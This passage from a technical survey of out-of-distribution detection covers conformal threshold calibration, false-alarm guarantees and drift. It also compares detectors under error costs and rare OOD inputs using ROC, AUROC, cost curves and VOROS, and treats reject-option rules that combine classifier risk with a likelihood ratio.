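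Both methods require the user to fix α beforehand. A designer who picks a threshold after looking at the calibration scores loses the guarantee. Bates and colleagues solve this by adjusting the p-values so that, with probability 1 − δ, the limit holds for every α at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 0.1, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. They keep the adjustment small for the smallest p-values, which are the ones that lead to alarms. A standard bound that adds the same amount to every p-value would add about 0.039, which is most of a 5% limit.

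They also measured how the adjustment for the stronger guarantee affects detection. On several outlier-detection datasets, they used a procedure meant to keep the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged inputs that are really ID, below 20%. The adjustment reduced the share of frauds detected in credit-card transactions from 68% to 61%, and detection on a dataset of handwritten digits from 42% to 10%. It also lowered the false discovery rate for unlucky calibration samples. Without the adjustment, one calibration sample in ten gave a rate above about 23% for the transactions and 27% for the digits. With it, those figures were 20% and 17%.

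Using one calibration sample for many inputs also makes their p-values dependent. If the sample happens to contain few high scores, the p-values of all new inputs come out too small. Fisher's method, a common way to combine the p-values of a batch, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that, in large samples with three test inputs for every calibration input, a Fisher test set to a 5% false alarm rate raises a false alarm about 20% of the time.

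Detectors that combine several scores need further protection, because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort the K p-values of an input from smallest to largest and flag the input if, for some i, the i-th smallest is at most

α i / (K × (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).

The sum of fractions allows for any dependence between the scores, and ε leaves a margin for an unlucky calibration sample. A smaller ε makes the test more sensitive but requires more calibration data. If the sample is large enough for the chosen ε and δ, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

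The cut-offs are strict. With eleven scores, ε = 1 and α = 0.1, one unusual score can set off an alarm by itself only if its p-value is below about 0.0015. The combination still worked well in the paper's experiments. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and 10% false alarms, it detected 97% to 98% of the images in each of four OOD datasets on one network. A detector using only the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's outputs, detected 73% to 81%.

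### Bands around an ROC curve

An ROC curve drawn from samples has the same weakness as a percentile, because the false-alarm rate on its horizontal axis is measured on those samples and may be lower than the true rate. Tong and colleagues replace the curve with an NP-ROC band, whose horizontal axis shows an upper limit on the true false-alarm rate that holds with probability 1 − δ. For each limit, the band shows a range for the detection rate.

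To draw the band, the designer holds out both ID and OOD inputs. For each candidate threshold, the designer fixes k and uses the binomial formula from the umbrella algorithm to find the smallest α for which v(k) is at most δ, whereas the algorithm itself fixes α and finds k. A similar calculation on the held-out OOD scores gives lower and upper limits for the detection rate.

Suppose 5 of 100 held-out ID inputs and 64 of 100 held-out OOD inputs score above some threshold. An ordinary ROC curve has a point at (5%, 64%). With δ = 0.05, the NP-ROC band places this threshold at a false-alarm limit of about 10%, with a detection rate between 55% and 72%. The true detection rate is inside that range with probability at least 1 − 2δ, or 90%.

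The bands can also show whether a difference between two detectors is more than noise. In a simulation by Tong and colleagues, one score was clearly better at limits below 5%, and another was clearly better over part of the remaining range. On gene-expression data from 498 tumour samples, the bands of two popular classifiers overlapped at every limit, so the data gave no firm reason to prefer either.

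*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) applies a related correction to benchmark metrics. It raises each measured false-alarm rate to a cautious upper estimate, redraws the ROC curve and computes the AUROC from the new curve. According to the paper, the corrected metrics are not necessarily closer to the true values. They are useful to someone who has to certify a detector and would rather underestimate its performance than overestimate it.

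### No guarantee of detection

All these methods control only false alarms. A detector that ignores its input and flags 5% of cases at random satisfies a 5% limit. Magesh and colleagues state that no theoretical guarantee on the detection rate is possible without prior information about the possible OOD distributions. An NP-ROC band does bound the detection rate, but only for the distribution that supplied the held-out OOD inputs.

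With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and a 5% false-alarm rate, the most elaborate detector that Reehorst and Schniter tested caught 99.3% of the house numbers in SVHN but only 54.3% of the images in CIFAR-100. Better calibration would not have narrowed this gap, because the in-distribution scores are the same for both datasets.

### When the ID distribution drifts

Conformal p-values guarantee the limit on false alarms only if the calibration inputs and new ID inputs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The guarantees for a single calibration sample also require the inputs to be independent. A thousand video frames from ten car journeys are not independent, so the formulas would make a threshold based on them look safer than it is.

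Drift breaks the assumption even when the calibration sample was ideal. Suppose a clinic calibrates its detector when ID scores follow N(0, 1), and a new camera then shifts them to N(0.5, 1). At the old threshold of 1.645, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6%. A larger calibration sample from before the change would not help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the old distribution. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that if new ID inputs tend to score higher than the calibration inputs, their p-values shrink and the average false-alarm rate is at least the nominal one. Calibrating on the training data can also raise the false-alarm rate, even without drift, because training examples often score lower than new ID inputs.

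Drift is hard to notice without labels. If 2% of the clinic's images are OOD and the detector catches 64% of them, it flags about 6% of all images before the new camera and about 14% afterwards. But the flagged share would also reach 14% if the clinic kept the old camera and the prevalence of OOD images rose from 2% to 15%. Someone has to inspect a sample of the flagged images to tell these cases apart.

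Recalibrating on recent inputs restores the guarantee, provided someone has checked that they are ID. *ConfHit* (2026) also mentions extensions of conformal p-values to covariate shift. These give more weight to calibration inputs of the kinds that have become more common, so the designer has to know or estimate how the distribution has changed. The designer also has to decide which changes the detector should tolerate, since images from a new camera might be what it should flag.

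### Thresholds set on the test data

Benchmarks usually set the threshold on the test data, which avoids the problem of calibration. Reehorst and Schniter do this in their experiments, although they derived a guarantee. They use the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the ID test images raise a false alarm, so they set the threshold and measure the error on the same images.

This probably makes little difference to their comparison, because with the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the true false-alarm rate should be within about half a percentage point of 5%. It matters more for smaller test sets. Tong and colleagues used ROC curves drawn on test sets with about 500 ID values to choose thresholds whose measured false-alarm rates were at most 5%. About 30% of those thresholds had a true rate above 5%.

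The version of FPR@95 that fixes the detection rate uses OOD test labels, which is a more serious departure from deployment. A benchmark closer to real use would set the threshold on a separate calibration sample of ID inputs, then report the false-alarm rate on new ID inputs and the detection rate on each OOD dataset.

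## Comparing detectors when errors have costs and out-of-distribution inputs are rare

A designer who can set a sound threshold on either of two detectors still has to choose between them. The choice depends on how much each error costs and how often OOD inputs arrive, and an ROC curve shows neither. Suppose, as before, that every false alarm costs C_fa and every miss costs C_miss, both measured in addition to what the input would have cost if the detector had sorted it correctly. If a doctor looks at every flagged scan, for example, the time spent on a scan that really is OOD counts toward neither C_fa nor C_miss, because the doctor would also spend that time when the detector is right.

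### Lines of equal cost

With F for the false-alarm rate and D for the detection rate, the earlier formula for the expected cost per input is

(1 − π) C_fa F + π C_miss (1 − D).

Two operating points, (F₁, D₁) and (F₂, D₂), cost the same when the extra false alarms at one of them exactly cancel the extra detections:

(1 − π) C_fa (F₂ − F₁) = π C_miss (D₂ − D₁).

Rearranging gives

(D₂ − D₁) / (F₂ − F₁) = (1 − π) C_fa / (π C_miss).

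All points with the same cost therefore lie on a straight line with this slope. Moving up reduces misses and moving left reduces false alarms, so lines nearer the top-left corner have lower costs. A designer can find the best threshold by sliding a line with this slope down from that corner until it touches the curve.

The slope equals the likelihood-ratio threshold for those costs, so the lines are steep when OOD inputs are rare. At 1% prevalence, the slope is 99 if both errors cost the same and 9.9 if a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm.

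The calculation assumes that F and D stay the same when prevalence changes. In *Cost Curves*, Drummond and Holte (2005) state that this assumption limits all ROC analysis. The assumption can easily fail in OOD detection, because OOD inputs may become more common when a new kind appears, and the detection rate for that kind may be different.

### When the curves cross

If one detector's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the upper detector can match the lower one's false-alarm rate at any threshold and detect at least as many OOD inputs. Its expected cost can therefore be at least as low, however common OOD inputs are and whatever costs are assigned to false alarms and missed detections.

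It seems uncommon for one classifier's ROC curve to be the highest everywhere. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, cites a comparison on ten datasets in which this happened on only one. He adds that people usually compare slightly different versions of the same system, whose curves are likely to cross.

If two concave curves cross, each detector is cheaper for some costs. Take a point on one curve that is above the other curve. The region under a concave curve is convex, so a straight line can separate that region from the point. When the lines of equal cost have the slope of this separating line, the point is cheaper than anything the other detector can do. The same argument works with the detectors swapped, so no ranking holds for all costs. (If a curve has a dent, the argument applies to its convex hull. Rising above another curve only inside its dent brings no advantage,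 since a threshold at one end of the dent is at least as cheap.)

For example, suppose detectors A and B both give ID inputs scores that follow N(0, 1). A's OOD scores follow N(2, 1), so A has the same pair of distributions used earlier. B's OOD scores follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 3, so some are extremely high but many others fall among the ID scores.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
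|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 49% |
| 1% | 37% | 59% |
| 5% | 64% | 67% |
| 10% | 76% | 72% |
| 20% | 88% | 76% |

The AUROC is 0.92 for A and 0.83 for B, so A would come well ahead of B in a benchmark ranked by AUROC. The ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 6.7%, where both detectors catch 69% of OOD inputs. A designer with a fixed limit on false alarms can choose without knowing the error costs, because B is better for any limit below 6.7% and A is better for any limit above it.

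A designer who wants to minimise cost has to find each detector's lowest-cost threshold. The costs below are per input, in units where one false alarm costs 1.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Slope | Lowest cost, A | Lowest cost, B | Cost of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.316 | 0.374 | 1.000 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.500 |

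In the first row, A does best at a threshold of 2.15, with 1.6% false alarms and 56% misses. Its cost is 0.99 × 0.016 + 0.1 × 0.56, or about 0.072. B does best at 2.61, with fewer false alarms (0.5%) and fewer misses (45%). When a miss costs 100 instead of 10, A becomes the better detector, even though OOD inputs are just as rare.

The ranking of the detectors by expected cost changes at a slope of about 1.7, which is the slope of the one line that touches both curves. At 1% prevalence, B has the lower expected cost unless a miss is more than about 59 times as costly as a false alarm. Drummond and Holte point out that the change has little to do with where the curves cross. The line touches A's curve at a false-alarm rate of about 10% and B's at about 3%, so under the costs that give this slope, neither detector should operate at 6.7%, where the curves cross.

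The threshold can matter as much as the detector. If the designer in the first row sets both detectors to the customary 5% false-alarm rate, the costs rise to 0.086 for A and 0.082 for B. Even the better detector has a higher cost at this rate than the worse one has at a good threshold.

### Precision when almost every input is ID

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are OOD:

precision = π D / (π D + (1 − π) F).

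Unlike F and D, it depends on prevalence. At its 5% threshold, A catches 64% of OOD inputs in every row of this table:

| Prevalence | Precision of A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% |

With a prevalence of 0.1%, a million inputs include 1,000 OOD ones. The detector flags 639 of them, along with 49,950 ID inputs, so only about one in 79 flagged inputs is OOD. Even a detector that caught all 1,000 would have a precision of only 2% at this false-alarm rate. Useful precision requires a far lower false-alarm rate, which means operating at the extreme left of the ROC curve.

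*Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) discusses hospital systems that warn of a patient's decline. Staff may learn to ignore such a system if most of its alarms are false. In a survey the paper cites, critical-care physicians in South Korea gave a median answer of at least 28.5% when asked what precision they would want.

A minimum precision q corresponds to a straight line through the bottom-left corner of the ROC plot, and acceptable operating points lie on or above it:

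D ≥ F × q (1 − π) / ((1 − q) π).

For q = 28.5% and a prevalence of 0.1%, the detection rate must be at least 398 times the false-alarm rate. Detector A can meet this requirement only with a threshold so high that it detects less than 5% of OOD inputs, while Detector B can meet it and still detect about half.

A threshold with low precision can still be the right one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, A's 5% threshold minimizes expected cost if the cost of a miss is about 275 times that of a false alarm, and that ratio may be reasonable for some dangers. But this calculation assumes that the cost of a false alarm is fixed. If people stop responding after the hundredth false alarm, later alarms lose their value, and the expected-cost formula no longer describes the system.

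### Does AUROC contain a hidden choice of costs?

Many people use AUROC to avoid assuming costs they do not know. Hand argues that using it still amounts to assuming costs, and different ones for each detector.

Let c be the false alarm's share of the two costs, C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss), so that c = 0.9 means a false alarm is nine times as costly as a miss. We scale the two costs to add up to 2, so that when they are equal, the expected cost is the error rate. Suppose also that an input with a higher score always has a higher probability of being OOD.

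1. For a given c, flagging an input is worthwhile when its probability of being OOD exceeds c. The best threshold is therefore the score T at which P(OOD | T) = c, and every threshold is the best one for some c.
2. The user doesn't know c, so the lowest achievable cost has to be averaged over many values of c, or equivalently over many thresholds. One way to weight the thresholds is to draw inputs at random from the stream and use their scores.
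3. Let f_in and f_out be the densities of ID and OOD scores. The weight on T is then π f_out(T) + (1 − π) f_in(T). Multiplying it by c leaves π f_out(T), and multiplying it by 1 − c leaves (1 − π) f_in(T).
4. The average cost becomes 2π(1 − π) times the sum of two integrals, one of F(T) f_out(T) and the other of (1 − D(T)) f_in(T). Each is the probability that a random ID input scores above a random OOD one, which is 1 − AUROC.

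The average of the lowest costs is therefore

4π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC).

Ranking detectors by AUROC gives the same order as ranking them by this average. But the average uses each detector's own probabilities P(OOD | T) as the values of c, so these values differ between detectors.

If half of all inputs are OOD, 24% of the weight for A falls on values of c above 0.9, compared with 2.4% for a weaker detector whose OOD scores follow N(1, 1). The gap arises because A often gives an input a probability of being OOD above 90%, and the weaker detector rarely does. But how serious a false alarm is depends on the clinic or car where the detector is used, not on the detector. The different weights don't change the ranking in this example, because A's ROC curve is higher everywhere. When the curves cross, the weights can determine which detector ranks first.

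Hand gives an example of two ROC curves, each with an area of 0.75. The AUC implicitly puts about 70% of its weight on the case in which both errors are equally serious for one curve, and none for the other. He also fitted two models to a small set of bank customers. The model based on their mortgage and other outgoings had a higher AUC (0.591) than the model based on age, dependants and owning a telephone (0.567). When he used the same weights for both models, the order reversed. Both models were close to useless, so the example shows that the two measures can disagree but is little evidence of how often they do on good detectors.

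Hand's alternative, the H measure, is defined by those single weights. It averages the lowest cost over a fixed distribution of c, divides by the average for an uninformative score, and subtracts the result from 1. Hand recommends that researchers choose the distribution based on their knowledge of the problem. He proposes the Beta(2, 2) distribution, with density 6c(1 − c), as a default, but admits that this is arbitrary. The default looks unsuitable for OOD detection because it gives only about 2% of the weight to cases in which a miss is at least ten times as costly as a false alarm.

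Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but reject his first step, because users don't always find the best threshold for their costs, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be best on the next. They instead consider a user who sets the threshold at the score of a randomly drawn input, whatever the costs, and they treat all values of c as equally likely.

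Since this threshold ignores c, its expected cost is the average error rate. If the drawn input is ID, the false-alarm rate averages one half and the miss rate averages 1 − AUROC. If it is OOD, the two averages are swapped. Weighting the cases by how often they occur gives

2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²) / 2.

This cost falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the distribution of c is the same for every detector. In that sense, AUROC is a coherent measure of cost.

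Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, extend the reply to users who do respond to costs. Their rule flags a share of inputs equal to the miss's share of the two costs, C_miss / (C_fa + C_miss). Averaged over all cost shares, the expected cost is

π(1 − π)(1 − 2 AUROC) + 1/3,

which is again linear in AUROC. They conclude more generally that a set of scores has no expected cost until someone says how the user will choose a threshold, and that each rule for choosing one has its own matching metric.

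That general point seems right, but these two rules make little sense when OOD inputs are rare. At 1% prevalence, choosing the threshold at random gives a cost of 0.492 with detector A, 0.493 with B and 0.490 with a perfect detector, compared with 0.010 for never flagging anything. Choosing the threshold according to the costs lowers the figure for A to 0.325, but if a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, this rule flags 91% of all inputs.

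A second version of that rule is more sensible. It takes prevalence into account by using the miss's share of the total possible cost,

x = π C_miss / (π C_miss + (1 − π) C_fa),

and flags that share of a sample that is half ID and half OOD. The average cost over all values of x is still linear in AUROC. With 1% prevalence and a miss ten times as costly, x is about 0.092, and the rule gives A a cost of 0.084, in the units of the earlier table. That beats never flagging, at 0.100, but is worse than the 0.072 of the best threshold.

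Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, agree that AUROC is coherent in one setting, where the threshold is set to flag a certain share of cases. A hospital or a fraud department may need to set it this way because it can examine only that share. If the share is still unknown, using AUROC amounts to treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Hand and Anagnostopoulos doubt that anyone believes this, since it makes examining almost no cases as likely as examining almost all of them.

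Their doubt is hard to answer for OOD detection, because a system that flagged half its inputs would be useless. Flach and colleagues stress that AUROC is still the probability of ranking a random pair of one ID and one OOD input correctly, whatever the error costs. But it isn't a good estimate of a detector's expected cost when nearly all inputs are ID.

### Convex hulls, cost curves and partial areas

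A designer who knows the prevalence and the costs doesn't need an average. The designer can use the sliding line to find the lowest-cost point on each detector's convex hull, then choose the detector whose point costs less. The hull also shows when a detector isn't worth using. At 1% prevalence, if a miss is more than about 340 times as costly as a false alarm, flagging every input costs less than applying any threshold to B's scores.

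This method depends on correct costs and prevalence, and on the chosen threshold performing as well in use as it did on the test data. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the second assumption optimistic. Drummond and Holte warn that using the same test data to choose a threshold and to estimate its cost biases the estimate, so the designer should measure the cost again on fresh inputs.

When the costs are uncertain, Drummond and Holte recommend plotting cost directly. The horizontal axis of a cost curve is x, the miss's share of the total possible cost. The vertical axis is the expected cost divided by the cost of getting every input wrong:

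normalised cost = x (1 − D) + (1 − x) F.

Each threshold becomes a straight line from its false-alarm rate at x = 0 to its miss rate at x = 1. The lower edge of all these lines is the detector's cost curve. A slope m in the ROC plot corresponds to x = 1/(1 + m), so the line that touches both ROC curves becomes the point where the two cost curves cross. The curves for A and B cross at x = 0.37, and B has the lower cost to the left of that point and A to the right. Cost curves also show the size of the difference. At x = 0.092, the normalised cost is 0.066 for A and 0.045 for B.

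The plot also includes the two trivial detectors, as diagonals. Drummond and Holte used these diagonals to reexamine an earlier study of ways to train a classifier on sonar signals when one error is up to ten times as costly as the other. In their approximate reproduction of the study's oversampling experiment, the classifiers beat both trivial ones only for x between 0.28 and 0.75. The two most extreme cost ratios were outside that range, so at those ratios giving every signal the same label would have had a lower cost. This was easy to overlook in the usual tables of results.

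Cost curves can also show whether a difference between detectors is larger than sampling noise. Checking whether the detectors' confidence intervals overlap is unreliable, because two detectors tested on the same images tend to make some of the same mistakes. Drummond and Holte instead resample the test inputs many times, keeping both detectors' decisions on each input paired, and compute an interval for the difference at every x. They found cases in which a difference was significant for some costs but not others.

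The curves can be used without knowing exact costs, but they still rely on the assumptions above that the cost per error is fixed and that F and D are stable. They also show only relative cost, so doubling both C_fa and C_miss leaves the curve unchanged even though the expected cost doubles. When OOD inputs are rare, most of the plot is irrelevant. At a prevalence of 0.1%, x is only about 0.01 even if a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, so a designer has to enlarge the left edge of the plot.

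The area under a cost curve is the average normalised cost if every x is equally likely. Flach and colleagues show that the H measure is a variation on this area that replaces x with c and equal weights with Beta(2, 2) weights. They consider neither change better justified than the original choice. But equal weights are no more natural here, because at 1% prevalence they put half the weight on cases where a miss costs at least 99 times as much as a false alarm.

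The partial area under the ROC curve is a simpler remedy. It averages the detection rate over a limited range of false-alarm rates, such as 0% to 5%. Over that range, the average is 48% for A and 62% for B, which reverses the order given by AUROC.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos note that whether a partial area is coherent depends on how someone chooses the range. False-alarm rates from 0% to 5% cover slopes above 3.6 for A but above 1.2 for B, so the partial area again evaluates the two detectors over different ranges of costs. This objection doesn't apply to a designer with a fixed limit on false alarms, because the partial area then compares both detectors under the same limits. The designer only has to assume that the eventual limit will fall within the range and that every value in it is equally likely.

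### VOROS and limits on alarms

Ratigan and Cowen (2025), in *The VOROS*, propose a metric for users who can give bounds on the costs and prevalence. They start with one value of x and the detector's cheapest operating point. A line of equal cost through that point divides the ROC square, and they measure the area on the costlier side, which they call the area of lesser classifiers. If the operating point is at least as good as both trivial detectors, this area is

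1 − (normalised cost)² / (2x(1 − x)).

The VOROS, short for "volume over the ROC surface", is the average of these areas over a range of costs. It equals the probability that a point chosen at random in the ROC square has a higher cost than the detector's best point. Ratigan and Cowen describe the range using 1 − x, the share of the total possible cost that comes from false alarms.

They tested three classifiers on breast ultrasound images, with malignant tumours as the positive class. A random forest had a higher AUROC than logistic regression (93.3% against 91.8%), and a higher VOROS (98.0% against 96.5%) when false alarms accounted for less than a third of the possible cost. When false alarms accounted for more than two thirds, logistic regression had the higher VOROS (98.4% against 98.0%). Problems with rare positives tend towards this second range unless misses are very costly.

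The areas that VOROS averages can be high even for a detector that never flags an input. At x = 0.092, the area of lesser classifiers is 94.9% for never flagging, 97.4% for A and 98.8% for B, because most points in the ROC square do very badly when false alarms dominate the cost. If one detector has a lower cost than the other at every x in the range, it has the higher VOROS. Otherwise, VOROS need not favour the detector with the lower average cost, because it averages a function of the squared cost.

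The bounds on prevalence and relative cost may not determine which detector is better. Suppose prevalence is between 0.1% and 1%, and a miss is 10 to 100 times as costly as a false alarm. The slope could then be anywhere from 0.99 to 99.9. A has the lower expected cost at the bottom of that range, and B has the lower expected cost above 1.7. Any single number that summarizes a detector's performance over the whole range depends on how the user weights the slopes within it.

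Ratigan and Cowen get such a range wrong in an example about credit-card fraud. They assume that 0.1% to 1% of transactions are fraudulent and that missing a fraud costs 500 to 5,000 times as much as a false alarm. The slope can therefore lie between 99/5,000 and 999/500, or from about 0.02 to 2. They instead pair 99 with 500 and 999 with 5,000, which gives a range from 0.198 to 0.1998. In that range, the classifier with the lower AUROC costs less. But the other classifier costs less once the slope exceeds about 0.28, which is well inside the correct range, so the stated bounds don't determine which is better.

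*Partial VOROS* adds two practical limits, a minimum precision and a maximum number of alarms. If staff can examine at most a share K of all inputs, then

π D + (1 − π) F ≤ K,

which is another straight line in the ROC plot, this time sloping downwards. The metric discards the part of the square that breaks either limit and measures the area of lesser classifiers in what remains.

A limit on the number of alarms is very restrictive when OOD inputs are rare. If a million inputs include 1,000 OOD ones and staff can examine at most 1,000 alarms, detector A finds about 130 of the OOD inputs and detector B finds about 460.

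Ratigan and colleagues derive their formulas by assuming that positive inputs are the minority and that the required precision is higher than the prevalence, since flagging at random already achieves a precision equal to the prevalence. They also assume that never raising an alarm is the costliest option within the limits. For a minimum precision of 28.5%, a miss must therefore be at least 2.5 times as costly as a false alarm. Both limits depend on prevalence, which in a benchmark only reflects how many images its designers put in each group. To apply the metric to an OOD detector, a user has to instead estimate the prevalence where the detector will run.

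## When the detector decides whether a classifier may answer

The comparisons so far penalized every false alarm equally. But when the detector decides whether a classifier may answer, some false alarms prevent wrong answers. The theory of the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to answer, takes this into account. It is older than OOD detection and originally dealt only with ID inputs.

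### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) is the usual source for the basic rule. Let r(x) be the classifier's conditional risk, meaning its expected loss if it answers on an ID input x, and let e₁ be the cost of rejecting an ID input. Answering costs r(x) on average and rejecting costs e₁, so the system should reject x when

r(x) > e₁.

The loss can depend on the kind of mistake. Suppose a skin lesion has a 5% chance of being malignant, the loss for calling a malignant lesion benign is 10, and the loss for the opposite mistake is 1. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for "benign" and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "malignant". The Bayes classifier, which gives the label with the lowest expected loss, answers "benign", and its conditional risk is 0.5. If the loss for referring the case to a doctor is 0.2, the system should refer it, even though "benign"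 is 95% likely to be right.

If every mistake has a loss of 1, the conditional risk is the chance of error, 1 − max over k of p(k | x). The maximum-softmax baseline uses the same formula, with the network's class probabilities in place of the true ones. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that entropy, another common measure of uncertainty, is not the optimal score for this loss. An input with class probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a higher entropy than one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0, but the classifier is less likely to be wrong about it (40% against 50%).

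### Adding out-of-distribution inputs

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) adds two losses to Chow's problem, e₂ for answering an OOD input and e₃ for rejecting one, with e₂ greater than e₃. As before, a share π of all inputs is OOD.

The best decision can be found separately for each x. The contribution of x to the expected cost is

- (1 − π) p_in(x) r(x) + π p_out(x) e₂ if the system answers,
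- (1 − π) p_in(x) e₁ + π p_out(x) e₃ if it rejects.

The system should reject when the first line is larger. Moving the terms with p_out to one side and dividing by (1 − π) p_in(x) gives

r(x) + (e₂ − e₃) × π/(1 − π) × g(x) > e₁.

The score is therefore the conditional risk plus a multiple of the likelihood ratio. Below, μ stands for the multiplier, which is (e₂ − e₃)π/(1 − π) here. With no OOD inputs, μ is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If p_in(x) is zero, g(x) is infinite and the system always rejects. Every label given to an OOD input incurs the same loss, e₂, so the best classifier is still the Bayes classifier for ID inputs.

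Solving the inequality for g(x) shows how this differs from the Neyman-Pearson detector:

g(x) > (1 − π)(e₁ − r(x)) / (π(e₂ − e₃)).

This is the earlier threshold for a designer with known costs, except that the cost of a false alarm is now e₁ − r(x), which varies between inputs. With e₁ = 0.2, a false alarm costs 0.18 if the classifier had a 2% chance of error. If it had a 50% chance of error, the cost is −0.3, so rejecting the input lowers the expected cost even if the input is certainly ID.

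The likelihood ratio g(x) is enough by itself if the classifier's risk r(x) is the same for every input, as it would be for a classifier that never errs on ID inputs. It is also enough if r(x) never falls as g(x) rises, because r(x) + μ g(x) then ranks inputs in the same order as g(x). Similarly, r(x) is enough by itself if g(x) never falls as r(x) rises. This may partly explain why softmax confidence often works well as a guard.

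In one special case, the rule has a simpler form. Suppose that rejecting costs e₁ whether the input is ID or OOD, and that any wrong answer costs 1, including any answer to an OOD input. The system should then reject when the total chance of a wrong answer,

1 − P(ID | x) × (1 − r(x)),

exceeds e₁. This is the score that Bitterwolf and colleagues studied in classifiers with a background class. It gave the earlier photographs of an obvious cat and a possible dog scores of about 0.15 and 0.55, although both were equally likely to be OOD. If rejecting costs 0.2, the system should answer on the first photograph and reject the second, and a detector that uses only g(x) can't do that.

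### A better ranking with a worse result

The following invented example has three types of input. Prevalence is 5%, e₁ is 0.2, e₂ is 1 and e₃ is 0, so μ is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053.

| Type of input | p_in | p_out | r | g | r + μg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Strange | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 16 | 0.94 |

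The optimal rule rejects ambiguous and strange inputs, since only their totals exceed 0.2. A detector that thresholds g can't do this, because clear inputs have a higher ratio than ambiguous ones. Its cheapest option is to reject only strange inputs, at a cost of

0.95 × (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.2) + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.106.

A detector that thresholds r can reject both types, and its cost is

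0.95 × (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.2) + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.063.

| Score | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Error rate on answered ID inputs | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.885 | 5% | 80% | 9.6% | 0.106 |
| r | 0.745 | 20% | 81% | 2.0% | 0.063 |
| r + μg | 0.865 | 20% | 81% | 2.0% | 0.063 |

The likelihood ratio has the highest AUROC, as it must, but its expected loss is about 70% higher than that of the other two detectors. Unlike g, r flags the ambiguous inputs, on which the classifier is wrong half the time. These count as false alarms on an ROC plot, so r's operating point looks worse than g's, with 15 percentage points more false alarms and only one point more detection.

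With a cost of 0.2 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, the fixed-cost formula from the previous section gives 0.020 for g and 0.048 for r, so a designer who relied on it would choose the wrong detector.

Whether r or g is the better score depends on the costs. If rejecting an ID input costs 0.6 instead of 0.2, the system should answer on ambiguous inputs and reject only strange ones. Thresholding r can't do that, because ambiguous inputs have the highest risk. The lowest cost is 0.125 with g and 0.139 with r. The sum r + μg is optimal at both rejection costs.

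### Limits instead of costs

Franc and colleagues note that the costs can be hard to state, partly because the classifier's loss and the cost of a rejection often have different units. They therefore also study versions of the problem with limits in place of e₁, e₂ and e₃. The quantity to minimise is the selective risk, the classifier's average loss on the ID inputs it answers:

selective risk = ∫ r(x) p_in(x) c(x) dx / ∫ p_in(x) c(x) dx,

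where c(x) is the probability that the system answers on x. One version sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum detection rate. The optimal detector again thresholds r(x) + μ g(x), but the two limits now determine μ and the threshold λ. Each number acts as a price, μ for letting through an OOD input and λ for turning away an ID one. Prevalence doesn't appear, which helps a designer who doesn't know it.

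Designers who know the prevalence can use another version, which replaces the minimum detection rate with a minimum share of ID inputs among those the system answers. The score has the same form, with different values of μ and λ.

Franc and colleagues illustrate the difference between scores with inputs that are single numbers. ID inputs belong to three classes, each normally distributed with variance 1. The classes have means of −1, 1 and 3 and make up 30%, 30% and 40% of ID inputs. OOD inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 0.2. The paper gives the OOD mean as 3, but its reported results match a mean of 2, near the boundary between two of the classes. The detector may reject at most 30% of ID inputs and must reject at least 80% of OOD inputs.

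| Score | AUROC | Error rate on answered ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| g | 0.88 | 15.7% |
| r + 0.2g | 0.86 | 14.3% |
| r | 0.76 | Cannot meet both limits |
| r + μg, with μ free | 0.88 | 13.3% |

The best discriminator has the highest error rate of the three detectors that meet the limits. All its false alarms fall in a wide band of inputs around 2. Rejecting this band catches about 95% of OOD inputs, although only 80% is required. The classifier still answers on inputs near 0, where it can hardly distinguish the first class from the second. The two-score method rejects a narrower band around 2 and some of the inputs near 0.

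The AUROC of 0.88 in the last row is the AUROC of g. For a method with two scores, Franc and colleagues draw the ROC curve by choosing the best μ separately at each point, and the best μ for telling ID from OOD inputs is infinitely large. The combination that achieves the 13.3% error rate has a lower AUROC.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, treat a further version, which Guoxuan Xia and Christos-Savvas Bouganis had posed in 2022. The name stands for selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution data. The false-alarm rate may not exceed α, and the aim is to minimise

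(1 − w) × selective risk + w × miss rate,

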